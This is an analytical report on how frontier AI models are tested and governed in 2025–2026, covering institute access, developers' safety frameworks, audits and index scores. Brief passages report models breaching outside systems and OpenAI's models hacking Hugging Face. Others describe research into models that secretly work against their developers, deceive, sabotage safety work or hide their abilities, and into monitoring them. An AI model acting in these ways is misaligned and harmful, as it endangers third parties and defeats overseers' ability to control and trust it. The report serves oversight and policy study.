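The American institute's agreements began in August 2024. In February 2025 the British institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, and *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* described its work as based on partnerships with the leading companies. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before and some after release, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025). It also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

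Access then became a diplomatic matter with the Mythos models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. UK AISI tested it in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

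The European Commission had no such access in May. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but could not yet speculate about access. He did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided whether the model would go to the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or one of its own departments.

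On 12 June the Trump administration issued an export-control directive against giving foreign nationals access to two models Anthropic had just introduced. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 was the same model with extra safeguards for general use. On its face, such a ban would cover a foreign institute's scientists as well as customers. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the Commerce Department had approved some renewed access to Mythos 5 after Anthropic worked with it on the security risks. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

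Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, the Financial Times reported. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed the exclusion when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who heads Parliament's business and trade committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access. Anthropic had halted its external cyber evaluations that summer after its models breached outside systems, but a general halt would not explain why access was limited to the United States. TNW also reported that Anthropic gave ENISA the older Mythos 5 at about this time.

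The problem seemed to spread three weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's statement that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, unless the Americans tested Astra first and finished early enough for the British to follow.

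On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American position, but the September request reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model Narayan named is Google's. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him crediting talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. He also conceded that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology" you have to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

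On 1 December, the institute published its Zero Energy results for three OpenAI models. It ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, so it clearly still had a working relationship with OpenAI. It plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

### Legal duty or good relations

This sequence suggests that access depends more on political and commercial relations than on legal duty. The government with the earliest view of Mythos Preview had no power to compel access, while the one with a binding law had no view of it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that its way of working has been under threat. A minister told Parliament that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.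 Access shrank in September when the White House reportedly intervened and grew again in October after ministers lobbied. Meta, which has not signed the Code, named eight outside testers for Muse Spark, while xAI, which has signed, named none for Grok 4.1.

The Commission could not demand a model until 2 August 2026, so its failure to get Mythos Preview in May shows little about what a legal duty achieves once a regulator can enforce it. It is also unclear whether the Commission asked for the model. By September, a month after the powers began, ENISA reportedly had Mythos 5, and the Commission was asking developers how much access they give external evaluators. The timing is consistent with legal pressure, but OpenAI's offer in May shows that a company might share a model without it. Giving an older model to a cybersecurity agency is also different from having the AI Office test a model before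 release.

Capacity is another explanation. UK AISI had years of practice and its own test networks. When asked how it would secure a powerful model, the Commission gave no specifics. A cautious developer might have preferred UK AISI even if the UK and EU had identical laws and equally good relations with Washington.

The claim also treats two different duties as one. The Code requires independent external evaluators, who can come from an American company or a British institute. Anthropic could therefore exclude every foreign government from testing Mythos 5.1 and still comply, if its American testers were independent and had adequate access. The law may affect whether outsiders test a model and what they test it for, while political decisions determine which governments take part. Outside tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos Preview covered exactly the Code's four default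 risks. One of these, harmful manipulation, does not appear in OpenAI's or Meta's list of outside tests. This overlap with the Code is the best sign that it has shaped external testing.

The claim looks right about the choice of government testers. The only binding legal act known to have changed access in 2026, the American export directive, reduced it.

### Longer engagements and audits

Testing just before release is also becoming less adequate, because companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months first. Outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished only after many OpenAI teams had begun to use the model. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and proposes to work out new controls with the companies. The institute says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

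ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Depending on the work, the organisations may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
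- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers.

On paper, this is much deeper access than GPT-5.5's testers had, and it is closer to the top level that Charnock and colleagues describe. OpenAI may also have had the Code in mind, but it linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had promised independent assessments of its safety controls. In September it had also pledged to embed outside evaluators, and California sued the company shortly before the announcement.

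Transluce's task is close to an audit because it examines the company's evaluations, not just the model. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine flagship models for its July index and found no mention of an independent expert checking the accuracy or quality of the developers' dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's framework commits the company to third-party audits, and the institute urged Google and Meta to set up such audits too.

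Illinois's SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of qualifying as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor receives all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act, and reports whether the developer substantially complied with its framework duties. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy.

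The publication rule would add something new, because pre-release testers currently have no comparable guarantee that anyone will see their findings. The audit would also let someone check promises about access. If a framework promised outside testers the helpful-only model for fifteen working days, an auditor could find from the contracts and access logs that they had it for six. Neither California nor New York currently requires an independent check of this kind. But a developer that had promised only to "consider" outside testing could pass the audit without allowing any.

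## What developers publish, and the first dispute over compliance

Auditors can check a developer only against its written promises, and the public can judge its tests only from what it publishes. SB 53 gave those documents legal force and a deadline. Developers may now be publishing more punctually, though the evidence is limited. It is harder to tell whether the law has changed what they promise, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a new document for regulators and kept an older voluntary policy alongside it.

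### When the safety documents appear

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. In 2025, developers did not always publish by then.

| Model | Public release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | Short model card in mid-April; fuller report on 27 June | About 3 weeks; 94 days |
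| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Announced on 8 April 2026 | None, going by Meta's announcement |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | None apparent |

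*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) assessed the 27 June report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the safety report on the same day that Fortune (2026) covered Muse Spark's release. For version 1.1, Meta (2026) stated its decision to release the model in the report itself.

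Two of the gaps have an explanation. Google had labelled the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. Both arguments would be harder to make under SB 53. A developer cannot exempt a model above the law's compute threshold by calling it less advanced. The law also treats letting outsiders use a model as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use that exception to cover a long public "experimental" phase.

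All three 2026 documents seem to have come out at the same time as their models. This is weak evidence that the laws had an effect, because OpenAI had already done the same with o3. Meta changed more, since it had published far less about Llama 4. In 2025, Google and xAI were late to publish, but the table has no 2026 model from either, so it can't show whether the law has made them publish on time. xAI's Grok 4 card did appear 18 days after the European duties began, but a model already on the EU market had until August 2027 to comply.

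### Anthropic's two frameworks

The clearest documentary evidence of a law's effect comes from Anthropic, which published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years, and that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning such commitments as models improved or competition grew. It said its RSP would remain voluntary and could go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

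On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the RSP with version 3.0. Earlier versions had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if it lacked them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the new version drops this language. Anthropic mainly argued that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research.

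Anthropic also argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Loosening those consequences could lead the company to interpret its own tests more honestly, but a positive result would also matter less.

The two documents now differ on evaluation as follows.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | RSP version 3.0 |
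|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Written for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements | Voluntary |
| Risks assessed | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated AI research |
| Thresholds | Capability tiers for the risks it covers | The next capability level only, where the old RSP specified safeguards two levels ahead |
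| Reporting | Serves as the public framework that California requires | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Revisions | Changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | Changelog and, for version 3.1, a marked-up copy |

The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than version 3.0 of the RSP. Version 3.0 doesn't mention cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under "active assessment", and it drops radiological and nuclear risks. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals. The next threshold for AI research has also changed, from a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic to one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Testing whether a model can replace a junior employee is therefore no longer enough to determine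 whether it has reached the threshold.

Anthropic kept running cyber tests after February, as its cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 show. The tests outlasted the company's voluntary promise to run them, which fits the idea that the law sets a floor, since the compliance framework still covers cyber offence. The pause pledge, which had no counterpart in California's law, disappeared. But cyber tests are a much smaller burden than stopping development, and a company whose models can break into computer networks would want to know that even without a statute. The comparison also involves only one company.

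Anthropic has since revised the RSP four more times, most recently to version 3.4, according to the changelog in the July copy of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that the changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts them. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic says it changed in the legally relevant document but can't check it. All the old versions of the RSP, which is voluntary, remain available.

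### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI then failed to follow that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

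The framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cyber risk. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. So the two sides read the same rule differently:

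- Midas Project: High cyber capability → misalignment safeguards
- OpenAI: High cyber capability and long-range autonomy → misalignment safeguards

OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. SB 53 would have let OpenAI change the rule, so if the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI could have avoided the problem with an amendment and a paragraph of explanation.

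Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy evaluations and the judgement of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

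This is the weaker part of OpenAI's defence. The company had rated the model High on cybersecurity as a precaution, but it left the safeguards off because the evidence on autonomy was uncertain. A consistent rule for uncertain results would have treated both abilities as present until tests ruled them out. The proxies may still have been accurate for this model.

The office of California's Attorney General told Nolan that it could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, or confirm or deny them. As of 10 February, the state had taken no public action on the complaint. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it.

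### What the other developers have written

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety framework the company keeps under the European Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force for practices that go beyond the law, much as the RSP does at Anthropic.

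In the new document, OpenAI explains its silence on harmful manipulation. It lists manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. The Code has led OpenAI to cover the subject in its documents again, but has not so far led it to publish a test.

On outside testing, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts, who may include independent evaluators. It describes three tiers of cyber-offence capability but attaches no specific safeguard to any of them. OpenAI's general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A complaint like the Midas Project's would be harder to bring under this text because it contains no specific safeguard that a critic could show was missing.

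Google, Meta and xAI also revised their main frameworks in 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Zhu compared the old and new versions commitment by commitment, and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its strength or the result that triggers it.

| 2026 revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Developer's explanation |
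|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Narrative |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | List of changes |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | List of changes |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None |

The largest expansion of commitments in the study came from Meta, which refused to sign the Code. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for a material change, and Zhu found no explanation for xAI's June revision. If xAI relies on this document in California and the changes were material under the statute, the missing explanation could be a breach. Zhu judges materiality for each commitment, while the law refers to the framework as a whole and does not define "material", so the two standards may differ.

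### Whether a binding framework promises less

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits the prediction that promises will be vaguer when they are enforceable, since it uses "may" when discussing outside experts and describes safeguards in general terms. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also fits, because a loosely worded rule gave OpenAI a defence. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document, so it can loosen the policy without changing the text it files under the law.

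The record before 2026 makes the prediction less convincing, because companies were already cutting back when no law bound them. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to continue enabling external research and government access. The second version, published in April 2025, left third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this change. Zhu counted 30 existing commitments that OpenAI weakened, removed or moved in that revision, and 2 that it strengthened.

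Across twelve revisions by seven developers, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them before SB 53 took effect, and 72 percent did afterwards. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for nearly half of the later weakenings. If Anthropic's revisions are excluded from both periods, the share in Zhu's counts falls from 75 to about 60 percent. Added commitments rose from 52 to 121, although 57 of the later ones are Meta's, and the Korean company Naver's count is probably too high because only a summary of its old framework is public.

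These figures are evidence, though not decisive, that the law did not cause a general retreat. They cover only six revisions on each side of the date. Counting commitments gives a trivial promise the same weight as a pledge to pause, and the added commitments may be easy to keep. Developers also knew by September 2025 that SB 53 was coming and could have trimmed their frameworks early.

The companies' explanations have not become more complete either. Zhu's strict measure is the share of material changes that a reader could not fully identify from the developer's own account:

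silent share = (unmentioned changes + changes mentioned only vaguely) / all material changes

Anthropic's account of the changes in version 3.0 of its framework left out 27 of the 86 material changes and mentioned 31 vaguely, a combined 67 percent. Across all revisions that came with an account, this combined share was 60 percent before SB 53 and 67 percent after. The law requires a company to explain why its framework changed, which it can do without listing the changes. Weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones (70 percent against 52 percent). Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

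Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu checked the coding with Anthropic's Claude models, which is awkward because the study includes Anthropic. The models' classifications matched Zhu's well on whether a commitment had become weaker but much less well on whether the company had announced the change, so the findings on the direction of the changes are firmer.

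OpenAI's later conduct also complicates the idea that companies want fewer legal obligations. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in June 2026 it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which proposed a federal framework based on the state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the framework would codify laws including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. On 21 August, a month after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53.

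OpenAI wanted California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI-control company AI Squared, who said such rules could give OpenAI an advantage. Established companies can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups, so the rules would be a "moat" around the leaders. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state requirements a year earlier. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

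Unlike SB 53, which holds developers to whatever they have written, the proposal would specify what they must do during a test. OpenAI said it had already put stronger safeguards in place, with "great cost and delays to frontier research". Whatever its motives, a rule requiring its competitors to do the same would add little to OpenAI's own burden.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public sees only part of what the laws require developers to write. In Europe, the AI Office receives the Model Reports and, within five business days, each update to a signatory's safety framework. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework serves as that summary under the Code.

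Outsiders also can't tell whether a confidential report is current. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. An old report could therefore mean that one of these conditions applied or that the company neglected to update it.

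In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose in writing, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Reports to the state are exempt from the California Public Records Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so journalists can't obtain them with a records request. The exemption protects summaries that might describe a weakness an attacker could use, but it also keeps the public from seeing them in the weeks or months when a company already uses its strongest model internally and no system card exists yet.

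Readers get a little more help from California's public documents, where they can at least see that something is missing. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

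Anthropic voluntarily narrows the gap with its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund consider their content broadly consistent with what companies must give California and the AI Office in confidence, and the reports explain why Anthropic went ahead with a model. Anthropic still decides what to redact. It commits to an independent review of a report only if the model is "highly capable", a very demanding standard, and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly.

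### How much the published tests explain

A developer can publish a report on time and still reveal very little about how good its tests were. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its items include how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, how the testers drew out the model's ability, how human experts score, and what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The checklist grades only the reporting, so a developer could do well by fully describing a poor test.

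Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, before the European duties began. Two people usually scored each test separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. The best-reported test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

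Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

One omission in the o3 report shows why such details matter. OpenAI tested the model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems, and reported a score of 59 percent, the same as its older model o1. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1. The easier version probably could not register further improvement, so the equal scores would lead readers to conclude wrongly that o3 was no better at virology.

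In the Gemini report, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how close the model was to an expert. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

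Reporting is poor for ordinary benchmarks too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a model setting. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers' reports were less complete. The weakness in safety reports is therefore partly a habit of the whole field, and SB 53 does little to change it. The statute requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, and a summary could omit every detail on the STREAM checklist and still comply.

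McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't safely publish a detail should show it to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the withheld detail.

Developers could publish some useful details without that danger. OpenAI says it sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a new risk tier, but its Frontier Governance Framework does not give them. If OpenAI had published its proxy-score threshold for long-range autonomy before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could have compared the model's score with that threshold.

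## Developers under different duties compared

The biggest visible improvement in the available scores came from Meta, which refused to sign the European Code. The scores do not show signatories improving while the other companies stood still, a pattern the Code would naturally explain.

### Who signed, and who is covered anyway

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Only the Safety and Security chapter covers dangerous-capability evaluations, and it is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Other companies may still sign that chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so signing doesn't show that a company has a model the chapter covers.

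xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July, two days before the European duties began. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other requirements of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It has to meet the transparency and copyright rules some other way, but on testing it made the same commitments as Anthropic and OpenAI, so for this comparison it counts as a signatory.

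Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of international affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats (2025). Article 55 of the Act and SB 53 still apply to Meta. UGGC Avocats also reports that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Refusing may therefore have given Meta more reason to document its testing.

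The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not signed either. The AI Act still applies to any model with systemic risk that they put on the EU market. Whether SB 53 covers them depends on training compute, which developers rarely publish. China requires algorithm filings, security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks of frontier AI or sets out how to assess them.

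None of these groups provides a clean control, which would be a developer with equally capable models and no legal duties. Meta has nearly the same duties as the signatories. The Chinese companies differ from the signatories in law and market, and at least DeepSeek also differs in capability, since it had no model among the top ten when the institute chose companies for its 2026 index.

Signing was also voluntary, and, as with the White House commitments, the most careful companies may have been the most willing to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already held the top three places in the index that the Future of Life Institute published on 17 July 2025, before any duty had begun, so any lead they have now is mostly one they already had.

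### How the AI Safety Index is made

The institute's index is the most useful source for this comparison because the institute has graded most of the same companies several times. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

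Seven outside experts in AI and policy then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the domains:

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

Risk Assessment is the domain closest to evaluation practice. Its six indicators cover dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. The domain makes up only a sixth of the total score, so a company that improved its grade there from a D (1.0) to a B (3.0) would gain 0.33 overall and might barely move in the ranking.

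The index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute can't verify their claims, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. The evidence also stops two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so the scores can't show the effects of enforcement.

Comparing signatories' scores with other companies' scores is also partly circular, because one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has signed the Code.

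The institute is also an advocate. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation when the Winter 2025 results came out. One of the graders, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and averaging limits the influence of any one of them, but the grades are still the judgement of a small panel.

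### The scores before and after

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's scores from Summer 2026 with those from the previous edition, Winter 2025. The Winter 2025 edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025.

| Developer | Code | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | B to C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | B to C+ |
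| Google DeepMind | Signed | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C+ both times |
| Meta | Refused | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | Not signed | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D+ to F |
| Alibaba | Not signed | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D to F |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D to D− |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | D to F |
| Mistral | Signed | – | 0.33 | – | F (2026 only) |

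The five signatories rank first, second, third, seventh and last. Their 2026 average is 1.59, against 0.89 for the other four. If five of the nine companies were picked at random, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight (15 of 126 possible combinations). The signatories weren't a random group, however, since the three leaders were ahead before they signed.

Looking at changes instead of levels removes each company's head start:

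estimated effect = average change of signatories − average change of the others

This comparison excludes Mistral because it has no Winter score. The scores of the four remaining signatories changed by an average of (−0.01 − 0.03 − 0.07 − 0.52) / 4, or −0.16. Those of the other four developers changed by an average of (0.22 − 0.24 − 0.11 − 0.55) / 4, or −0.17. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.01 on a scale of 4.3, which is negligible.

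That estimate also depends heavily on which companies are included. It rises to 0.13 without xAI and to 0.14 without Meta, but falls to −0.11 without DeepSeek, which would mean that signing made companies worse. If leaving out one company can change the sign of the estimate, the sample is too small to detect an effect of any plausible size.

The choice of baseline matters as much. The November 2025 edition came before SB 53 took effect but three months after the European duties began, so it is a poor baseline for the Code. The July 2025 edition predates the European duties, but it used different indicators and did not include Alibaba. Measured from July, the four signatories fell by 0.03 on average, while Meta, Z.ai (then listed as Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek rose by 0.21, so the estimate becomes −0.24. This is weak evidence that the Code did harm, because xAI accounts for most of the result.

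Some of the score changes between editions probably reflect turnover among the graders. Two of the eight Winter experts left and one new expert joined. If all seven grade a domain and one gives a C+ where a predecessor would have given a B, the company's overall score falls by about 0.02 (0.7 points divided by seven graders and six domains). The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are about that size. OpenAI's 0.03 drop turned its C+ into a C in the institute's table, although the accompanying text still gives it a C+.

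The grading standard may also have become stricter as the legal requirements grew. In 2026 the institute showed its experts the relevant provisions of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, as well as the Code. It told them to treat these as context and not as a grading rule, but an expert who has just read what a law requires may grade the same conduct lower. This might help explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba fell from a D to an F in Risk Assessment, even though they had published nothing about elicitation in either edition. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current-harms domain, neither of which concerns how a company tests its models.

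Meta, which did not sign the Code, is the only company whose Risk Assessment grade improved. Because that domain is the closest to what the Code regulates, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that signing led companies to test better, or at least to disclose more about their tests.

### Meta's improvement

Meta started from a low point. Its score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate scorecard of how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). The average score fell from 58 to 40, partly because the researchers changed the criteria and added new companies, but Meta's fell 11 points more. The researchers assessed Llama 4 for the 2025 score (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

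In April 2026 Meta published its long safety report on Muse Spark, which describes its elicitation methods in detail and names eight outside testers. Without safeguards, Muse Spark met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta concluded that its mitigations reduced this risk to "moderate or lower". It also rated loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower" and cyber risk moderate.

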